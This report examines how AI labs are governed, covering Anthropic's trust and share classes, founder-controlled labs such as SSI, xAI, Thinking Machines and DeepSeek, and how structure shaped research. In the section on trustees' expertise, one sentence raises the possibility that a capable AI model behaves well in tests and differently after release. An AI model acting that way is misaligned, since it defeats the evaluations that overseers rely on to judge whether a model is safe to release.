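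Anthropic wanted the trustees for extreme cases and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business, where it thought profit and public benefit usually went together. The trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

The idea for the trust dates from Anthropic's first funding round, when the 2021 investment documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee that would not elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. It then created a special share class, Class T, for the trust alone to hold.

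Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of interviews. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity that supported the effective altruism movement. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors have a formal vote on who joins.

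Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from that group. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the other trustees in October 2026 were Stubbs, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. His move sets an awkward precedent because, although trustees have no financial stake while they serve, one who hopes for a senior job at the company afterwards may not want to upset its managers.

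The trust gained its seats on the board in stages, over time and as Anthropic raised more money. It was due to have a majority by 2027 at the latest, and reportedly had the right to choose one by the end of 2024, but it was slow to use that right. Its first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later, and Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority for the first time, with four of the seven seats.

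That majority lasted about a month, because Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines. Nothing suggests that it did, but by leaving the seat empty, the trustees gave up most of the advantage of a majority for several months.

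### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The listing added a second source of control, a company owned by the seven founders. Anthropic divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, adding up to 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
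| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares give holders a financial stake but no votes, and they convert to Class A shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. OpenAI also has a Class N, but it lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint OpenAI's directors.

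Two imaginary elections show how the founders and the trust divide their power. Three of the seven directors are ordinary ones, whom shareholders elect in a general vote. If everybody votes, a candidate's share of the total is

$$0.501\,f + 0.499\,a$$

where $a$ is the fraction of Class A votes the candidate wins, and $f$ is 1 if the founders' company backs the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the founders back one candidate, and holders of 90 per cent of the Class A shares prefer another. The founders' candidate gets 50.1 per cent plus a tenth of 49.9 per cent, or about 55 per cent, and wins. Even if every Class A share opposed the founders, they would still win by 50.1 to 49.9.

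The public can decide the result only if the founders disagree with one another. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. In the formula, $f$ then equals $a$, so the candidate with 90 per cent of the Class A votes gets 90 per cent of the total.

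The other four directors are Class T directors, and only the trust's share counts in votes on them. The trustees could remove one of them even if the founders and every Class A holder objected.

The four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the three chosen by the founders, but the trustees can't tell their directors how to vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can offer advice and replace a director who ignores the mission.

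Delaware law normally requires the board and then the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the company's charter. The trust's directors could therefore block a sale of Anthropic in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

The founders need very little stock to keep this power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and their combined holdings make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake, which would leave the founders with about 2 per cent of Anthropic but still 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Issuing more shares would not reduce their share of the vote.

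Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, which will give money to charities and perhaps to people who lose their jobs to AI. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they give the fund no say in what Anthropic does. Unlike OpenAI's Foundation, Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to favour speed. None of them sits on the company's board either, so they can dismiss directors without losing seats of their own.

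Rijo reported that Anthropic amended the filing in early November to add its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. When the shares began trading on 19 November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the same division of power, with four directors for the trust and 50.1 per cent of the general votes for the founders.

### Overriding the trust

Anthropic limited the trustees' power when it introduced the trust in 2023. Its "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, though Anthropic expected most changes to come from an agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders.

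The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority would grow over time. They reasoned that Anthropic would need to correct mistakes early on and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. Neither account gave the percentages.

loops looked for the override in the company's charter shortly before the prospectus came out, and did not find it. Under the charter, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock unless the trust agreed, along with supermajorities of several classes. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Nor had it published a separate voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

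Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Before the listing, people worried instead that Amazon and Google might use their large stakes to remove the trustees, or that an activist investor might buy enough shares to put profit first, then sell them once the price had risen.

The new share classes make both much less likely. Class N shares have no general votes, and Class A shares can never add up to more than 49.9 per cent. If the override depends on general votes, outsiders can't reach any supermajority without the founders.

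The founders could reach the required majority far more easily. If ending the trust took 75 per cent of the general votes, for example, the founders' company would supply 50.1 percentage points and need the other 24.9 from Class A, or about half of that class's votes. If the threshold were 85 per cent, it would need about 70 per cent of them. Requiring separate approval by the employees would make the override harder to use, but only if the employees were willing to refuse.

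Anthropic's employees might not side with the trustees in a dispute. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in November 2023, when they stood to lose a very large share sale. Anthropic's employees also hold valuable stock, and might well trust the Amodeis more than four or five trustees they hardly know. But many of them joined because of the company's mission, and some would probably resist an attempt to abolish the trust meant to protect it. There is no way to know which would matter more without a real dispute.

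In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They know the technology and have kept the company together for almost six years without losing a founder. But the trust was useful partly because its members did not run the company. If the founders can end the trust with their employees' help, it protects the mission mainly against outside investors and much less against the founders themselves.

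### After the founders

The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain at the company. The public would then decide the elections for ordinary directors, while the trust would keep its own share, which does not expire.

Anthropic would also divide its board into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies used to adopt this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer had to win two annual elections in a row to control most of the board. Large American companies have mostly dropped it because it also makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

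An investor who wanted to take over Anthropic at that point could win all three ordinary seats and still face four directors chosen by the trust. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have gone. The trustees would then matter far more than they do now, and they alone would choose their successors.

Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. If the share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but this would help only if a shareholder was willing to sue to enforce them.

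### Too weak or too strong

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, published a blog post called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not released the trust's terms, so outsiders couldn't tell how many shareholders it would take to overrule the trustees, and the trust had not yet announced a director. The trust has now appointed four directors, and no outside investor can vote them off the board, so "powerless" looks too strong. But his main complaint, that a trust is only as strong as the rules for abolishing it, still applies.

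Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, argued with Lucian Bebchuk in 2020 that directors put shareholders first because investors appoint them and their pay often follows the share price. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, Tallarita wrote that even creative corporate structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" as long as AI companies need such large investments. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) summarises both arguments.

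The trust answers the part of Tallarita's argument about who appoints directors, but it doesn't reduce the company's need for money. Anthropic's spending commitments have made that need far greater than it was in 2023. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier 2026), a podcast recorded after the prospectus came out, Tallarita discussed what would make a safety promise last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. His earlier reasoning suggests that such a promise is more likely to last if the people who would gain from dropping it can't do so. Anthropic's design stops public shareholders from dropping it, but not founders and employees with large shareholdings.

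Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, accept that trustees may do too little but warn that they may also do too much. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In 2021 the board tried to stop sales of Ben & Jerry's in Israel by announcing that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream there. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. The next year Unilever responded by giving the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

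Fried and Reiter put the attempt to dismiss Altman in the same category, since it nearly destroyed OpenAI and ended with most of the directors gone. They think Anthropic may have avoided such a disaster because its shareholders could dismiss the trustees, a power they call a "kill switch". Two failures and one company without a crisis are not much evidence for this. Anthropic may have avoided a crisis simply because its trustees have never tried to stop the founders from doing anything important. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes.

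In May 2026, when their paper came out, they could still describe the switch as a protection for investors. The listing has changed that, because public shareholders can't use the switch without the founders. This is one reason some investors dislike the design. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, complained that the company seemed to want Wall Street's money while giving investors little say.

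People bought the shares despite that complaint. Unequal votes have become common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This doesn't prove that founder control raises returns, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes.

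Fried and Reiter also argue that if Anthropic's directors gave up a profitable but dangerous product, a rival without trustees like Anthropic's could sell it instead, and better trustees couldn't fix that problem. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic takes a similar view in its prospectus, where it says the whole industry must slow down together.

### Who would recognise a dangerous model?

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and none had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

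These choices are defensible. The trustees' main job is to pick directors, and people who have run large institutions should be good at judging whether an executive is honest and can say no to a chief executive. Bernanke had to make decisions during the 2008 financial crisis with poor information and very little time. Trustees can also ask outside experts for help with technical questions.

The defence would be stronger if the trust had put a safety specialist on the board. Its four choices so far have been business executives, one of whom had also worked in government. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Narasimhan knows how to run a drug company, whose products can kill people and must be tested before they are sold. But a drug trial measures harm to patients who have taken the drug, whereas a capable AI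 model might behave well in tests and differently after release.

It is also unclear who at Anthropic would make the final decision about a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to leave such a decision to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". If the managers went ahead, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, persuade the directors to step in, and replace any who refused, which could easily take longer than a release.

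Anthropic's listing has increased these worries. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) cites critics who said the listing would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. The trust has moved away from that movement too. It used to have close ties to effective altruism, and is now made up mostly of senior figures from government and science. Christiano, the only AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

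## Labs controlled by their founders or owners

A founder or owner is in charge at Safe Superintelligence (SSI), xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek, and no outside body has the job of protecting the lab's mission. By contrast, Anthropic's founders share power with a group of trustees, and OpenAI's chief executive answers to directors chosen by a nonprofit.

Control by a founder or owner lets a lab act quickly. One person can refuse a takeover or move everyone to a new idea within days, whereas DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years. The lab also doesn't need a product if its investors agree to wait. Two of the four founders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had also seen a more independent board fail at OpenAI. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and Murati, then chief technology officer, briefly ran the company afterwards.

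The drawback is that the mission depends on very few people. If the founder changes their mind or sells the company, nobody has a duty to object.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It said its business model would protect the research from short-term commercial pressure, but did not explain how. Hetzner (2024) noted that the company had not said whether it would cap investors' profits, as OpenAI then did. SSI has not published its share structure, so outsiders don't know whether investors could outvote Sutskever.

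SSI had ten employees and no product when it raised its first $1 billion, according to Peers in *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*. One of the investors was NFDG, a fund that Gross ran with Nat Friedman.

Investors can be patient with a company like SSI while its valuation is rising. If the first investors bought 20 per cent of SSI for $1 billion, and the second round in 2025 reduced that to 18.75 per cent of a company valued at $32 billion, their shares were worth $6 billion within a year, although SSI had still not released anything. But they can turn that gain into cash only by selling their shares, and Sutskever has turned down the only buyer known to have wanted the whole company.

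Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused to sell, and Meta hired Gross, who was SSI's chief executive. In SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross had left on 29 June, that he was taking over as chief executive himself and that Levy would be president. The technical team already reported to Sutskever, so the research leadership didn't change. Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody else from SSI had joined Meta. SSI lost its best-connected fundraiser, but this doesn't seem to have hurt it much, since it later raised more money than it had while he was there.

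In the same interview, in November 2025, Sutskever described SSI's research in broad terms. He wants to know why people can learn from much less experience than AI models need. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, partly because they can tell how well they are doing without a teacher telling them. Sutskever thinks a better learning method, which he would not discuss, could give machines a similar ability. He compared the result to "a superintelligent 15-year-old", who would know little at first but could go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. This description is much closer to Peter Voss's definition of general intelligence than to OpenAI's.

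Patel asked how SSI could compete after raising $3 billion in total, when public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Sutskever replied that other labs divide their research computing among many projects and need large staffs to support their products. If OpenAI split $5 billion a year equally among ten lines of research and SSI spent $1 billion a year on one, SSI would have twice as much for that line. He added that the experiments behind the transformer each used no more than 64 processors.

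The weakness in this argument is that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Patel pointed out that researchers trusted the transformer because it kept working as they made it bigger. Sutskever accepted that more compute helps a lab build the best possible system, and eight months later he sought more. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it had invested in SSI and would help it increase its compute about tenfold. Sutskever said the lab now had "research that is worthy of scaling up". NVIDIA had seen some of that research before it invested, but the public has not.

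Neither company disclosed the amount, but Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* put it at $5 billion, according to ifeng's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Sutskever had said the previous November that SSI had raised $3 billion, so the deal would bring its total to about $8 billion. The same article cites an estimate by the data company PitchBook that SSI had already raised $7 billion before the deal. The two earlier totals are hard to reconcile unless SSI raised another $4 billion without announcing it.

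SSI has kept its promise not to release a product before superintelligence. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports that SSI had about 50 staff and had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one investor, Gavin Baker, expected a launch within days and that others were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress, but no launch followed. FutureSearch puts the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 at 3 per cent, and the chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 at 40 per cent.

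Sutskever is less committed than he was to the promise that SSI would go straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he answered, "Maybe." He thought the work might take too long, and he had come to believe that people can't prepare for powerful AI until they have seen it. Patel compared AI safety to the reliability of aeroplanes and the Linux operating system, which improved largely because people used them and engineers fixed the faults. Sutskever said that even the original plan would involve a gradual release, and that his change of mind might affect the company's plans.

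His new position is reasonable and may well be safer than the old one. But the change concerns the promise on which he founded the company, and no trustee or outside director has to approve it. He also expected the kind of system he described to take 5 to 20 years. If he is right, investors holding out for it may have to wait until between 2030 and 2045.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with 11 other people, most of them researchers from leading labs. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission, xAI dropped its status as a benefit corporation, which had legally committed it to a public benefit. The company did not announce the change, and CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025.

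The legal effect was probably small, because a benefit corporation's duties are hard to enforce. But the episode showed how easily an owner can remove a safeguard that depends on the owner's consent.

Musk then merged xAI with two of his other companies. In March 2025 it combined with X, formerly Twitter, in a share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. In February 2026 SpaceX bought the combined business at a valuation of $250 billion and valued itself at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the enlarged company. Musk controlled both sides of each deal, so the prices are a poor guide to what an independent buyer would have paid.

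In July SpaceX renamed the lab SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. It is now part of a listed company, but Musk still controls it. SpaceX's Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and his Class B shares carry ten. If he owns $b$ Class B shares and everyone else owns $a$ Class A shares, his fraction of the votes is:

$$\frac{10b}{10b + a}$$

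Musk owned about 42 per cent of SpaceX's stock before the listing, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). If all his shares were Class B and all other shares were Class A, the formula would give him 88 per cent of the votes. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his actual share of the votes at 85.1 per cent. The figures differ because the holdings are not split so neatly between the two classes. On the same assumptions, he could reduce his stake to just over 9 per cent of the stock and keep a majority of the votes.

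Fortune (2026) noted that the Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors on their own. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its prospectus, warns investors that Musk will control the outcome of any matter that needs shareholders' approval. It adds that SpaceX will use Nasdaq's exemptions for a "controlled company", which waive the usual rule that most directors must be independent. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the general votes, but a trust chooses most of that company's directors, and SpaceX has no similar arrangement.

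Two of the other founders of xAI, which Musk controlled, left in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he reorganised the staff into four groups: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and Macrohard, a planned software company run by AI agents. Musk told employees, "What matters is velocity and acceleration." xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, but all four groups were building commercial products.

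A month later Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By 28 March the last two of his 11 co-founders had reportedly left, leaving him as the only founder, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). One of the two, Manuel Kroiss, had led the team responsible for the first stage of training.

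xAI kept working, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) listed its Grok 4.5 among the new models of July. An owner who can afford it can hire new researchers, and xAI already had one of the world's largest collections of AI processors in Memphis.

That hardware is expensive. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It also accounted for $7.7 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending that quarter. SpaceX's cash fell by $8.9 billion in those three months, to $15.9 billion. At that rate, the company would have run out of cash before the end of the year without new money, and it planned to raise up to $75 billion from its listing.

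Axios reported that Anthropic, one of xAI's rivals, had also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 80 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Musk can therefore make money from AI even if Grok falls behind, which is good for shareholders but gives him less reason to reserve his processors for xAI's research.

### Thinking Machines Lab

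Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. It is a public benefit corporation, but Murati holds most of the formal power. The Information reported in 2025 that she has one more board vote than all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary shares, and the team agreed to let her cast those votes. The company has not published these terms.

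If the reports are accurate, the directors could not fire Murati the way OpenAI's directors fired Altman. Investors accepted this and put in about $2 billion in July 2025, at a $12 billion valuation. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia took part.

Thinking Machines says it wants to build AI that people can understand and adapt to their own needs. Its first product, Tinker, came out in October 2025. A researcher who uses Tinker writes the training procedure and supplies the data, and the lab runs the training on its own processors. This lets a university group adapt a large open model without managing hundreds of machines. Tinker also gave the lab a way to earn some money before it had a leading model of its own.

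Murati could not use her votes to stop colleagues from resigning. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. In January 2026 Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. Within an hour OpenAI said it had hired Zoph along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher. Lilian Weng later left too. Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, who had helped create PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build neural networks.

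These departures probably hurt Thinking Machines more than Gross's departure hurt SSI. Zoph, Metz and Weng had led or done important research at OpenAI, and investors had backed Thinking Machines largely because of its team.

Thinking Machines had grown from about 30 employees to 120 by March 2026, according to AI Productivity, and that month Nvidia agreed to invest more and to supply processors needing at least a gigawatt of power. A data centre of that size costs tens of billions of dollars, many times what Thinking Machines had raised in 2025. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) noted that Tinker was still the lab's only product, and that the lab had said little about when it would release its own advanced models. A lab with commitments this large will need large revenues or more investors, regardless of who controls its votes.

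### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023, with money and computers from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund uses computer models to trade shares, and had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022.

In early 2025, Chinese company records showed that Liang controlled about 84 per cent of DeepSeek. People connected with High-Flyer held most of the rest. DeepSeek does not publish full accounts or the terms on which High-Flyer supports it.

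DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that he had no plans to raise money soon, and that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem than funding. He had found that venture funds wanted to be able to sell their shares quickly. DeepSeek had still taken no money from them when its R1 model made it famous in January 2025.

Liang could accept investors and still keep control. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. If DeepSeek issued new shares that gave investors 20 per cent of the company, his holding would fall from 84 per cent to about 67 per cent, just above that threshold. Investors might affect the lab's priorities more than his control, since they would probably ask when DeepSeek planned to make money.

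DeepSeek's published costs help explain how a hedge fund, High-Flyer, could support it. The lab reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million processor-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments and hardware purchases. If DeepSeek spent the same proportion of its research computing on final runs as the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax, V3 would have cost between $25 million and $45 million in all. A successful fund could pay that, but High-Flyer's income depends on the markets, and in December 2021 the fund publicly apologised to its investors for heavy losses.

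Liang hired mainly new graduates, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. He told 36Kr that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from a job overseas. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University studied the careers of more than 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never left China to study or work. Recent graduates cost less than famous researchers, and Liang thought they were more willing to try unfamiliar approaches. The V3 report names about 200 contributors, including business staff and people who labelled data.

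DeepSeek has few layers of management. Liang said that staff could use the processors without asking for approval and could recruit colleagues to work on their ideas. If an idea looked promising, the lab's leaders gave it more resources.

One such idea was multi-head latent attention. When a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier word to avoid recalculating them, and in a long text these numbers fill much of a processor's memory. A young researcher at DeepSeek became interested in compressing them, and Liang formed a team that spent several months making the idea work. In V2, the method and related changes cut the stored data by 93 per cent compared with the lab's previous large model. This was especially valuable because DeepSeek could not buy all the processors it wanted.

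DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, and it released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use. Liang argued in 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, and that a lab's lasting advantage comes from what its staff learn. He also said that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Releasing models openly is easier for DeepSeek to sustain because its owner doesn't need it to cover its costs through sales.

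Fame made DeepSeek's staff more attractive to competitors. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V2, went to lead AI model development at the electronics company Xiaomi. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. If that is true, the company and the authorities had begun to use travel restrictions, as well as interesting work, to keep people.

### When founders leave or money runs short

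| Lab | Who controls it | Main source of money | Founders who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever runs it; voting rights not public | Venture funds and Nvidia | 1 of 3 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its listing | SpaceX and its shareholders | All 11 apart from Musk |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Murati, through reported special voting rights | Venture funds and Nvidia | 4 |
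| DeepSeek | Liang, with about 84% in early 2025 | High-Flyer | Liang remains |

Founders who controlled the votes could block a takeover, but they could not stop other companies from hiring their staff. Meta could not buy SSI or Thinking Machines without the founder's agreement, so it hired a co-founder from each. SSI coped best, because Sutskever led both the research and the company and only one person accepted Meta's offer. With Sutskever in both roles, SSI would be in serious trouble if he left, and it has not published a plan for replacing him.

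xAI has survived the loss of nearly every founder because it depends more on Musk's money than on any one scientist. When its costs became too large for a start-up, he put it inside a company with revenue from rockets and satellite internet. An independent board might have objected to the price or asked for a slower plan. The rescue was quick because he didn't need to persuade one, but SpaceX's other shareholders now carry part of the cost of his AI lab.

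SSI and Thinking Machines have no parent company to rescue them, and both have taken investment from Nvidia. CTech also lists Google among SSI's backers. Investors that supply a lab's computing can influence it without controlling its board, as at Anthropic.

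## How structure and money changed the research

By 2026 most of the AGI labs, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, had concentrated on large language models, despite having very different owners. Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company, OpenAI answered to a nonprofit and DeepSeek answered to a hedge fund manager. Either ownership affects the choice of topic less than the founders expected, or something else pushed every lab in the same direction.

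Beichen Lu, James Evans and three colleagues examined about 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They suggest that a breakthrough can attract so many researchers to the successful approach that fewer different ideas remain for the next discovery. Popular AI notes in *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) that this is still a hypothesis. The proposed effect does not depend on boards or investors, so it is a possible explanation for what a lab studied other than the lab's structure.

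### Too few labs to compare

The ideal test of how structure changed the research would compare two labs that differ only in structure, but no such pair exists. The labs differ in at least their legal form, funding source, founders' beliefs about how to build AGI, and founding year. Even if each of these had only two possible values, there would be $2^4 = 16$ combinations and only about half a dozen labs to compare.

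The founders also chose the structure and the research together. In 2017, OpenAI's leaders concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, which gave them reason both to look for investors and to prefer methods that improve with scale. Because this belief caused both the investment and the change in research, their happening together is not enough to show that the money changed the research.

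Timing helps a little in working out what changed the research, because a cause has to come before its effect. Comparing labs also helps. Google Brain had the same owner as DeepMind but never tried to become independent, so DeepMind's talks with Google probably didn't cause anything that happened at both labs.

Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, relied heavily on Hassabis, who has his own views about why things went wrong. Former employees who criticise a lab have often left after losing an argument there. The OpenAI emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence in one way, because their writers did not know how things would turn out, but many became public because one side in a lawsuit wanted people to read them. Even if all of Mallaby's account is right, it may not offer a simple lesson about structure. Digitopoly's *Book Review*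 (2026) found that Google and OpenAI faced similar conflicts between public duty and business, and that neither looked better than the other.

### Why DeepMind was late to language models

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, the same month that DeepMind's leaders prematurely announced a separation from Google. Mallaby suggests that the separation negotiations distracted Hassabis just when he might otherwise have noticed what the transformer could do.

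DeepMind's leaders also expected AGI to come from agents that learn by acting in a world, as DQN did in Atari games, rather than from language models. A language model only predicts text, and many people at the lab thought this was a poor way to learn what words refer to.

The lab's other work fits this second explanation better, because DeepMind fell behind mainly in a field that its leaders considered unpromising. If the talks had taken up too much of their attention, the rest of the research would probably have suffered too. But DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, in December 2017. The lab won its first protein-folding contest a year later, and in January 2019 it announced that a program had beaten professionals at the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

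DeepMind also began to catch up during the talks. It trained a language model called Gopher in November and December 2020, about half a year after OpenAI published GPT-3 and several months before Hassabis told staff that the negotiations had failed. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind published nothing about it for another year.

In March 2022 DeepMind showed that it and its rivals had been building such models inefficiently. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

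$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A lab with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. OpenAI's research in 2020 had favoured size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and text should grow together, at about 20 tokens for each parameter.

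DeepMind tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion tokens for Gopher. By the formula, training took similar amounts of computation, about $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent and Gopher 60 per cent. By the spring of 2022, then, DeepMind was no longer behind in research on language models.

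DeepMind even had a chatbot, Sparrow, but not a product that the public could use. It published its paper on Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. *Book Review*, a newsletter article about Mallaby's biography, mistakenly includes Sparrow among the early responses to ChatGPT that Google shelved or that missed the mark.

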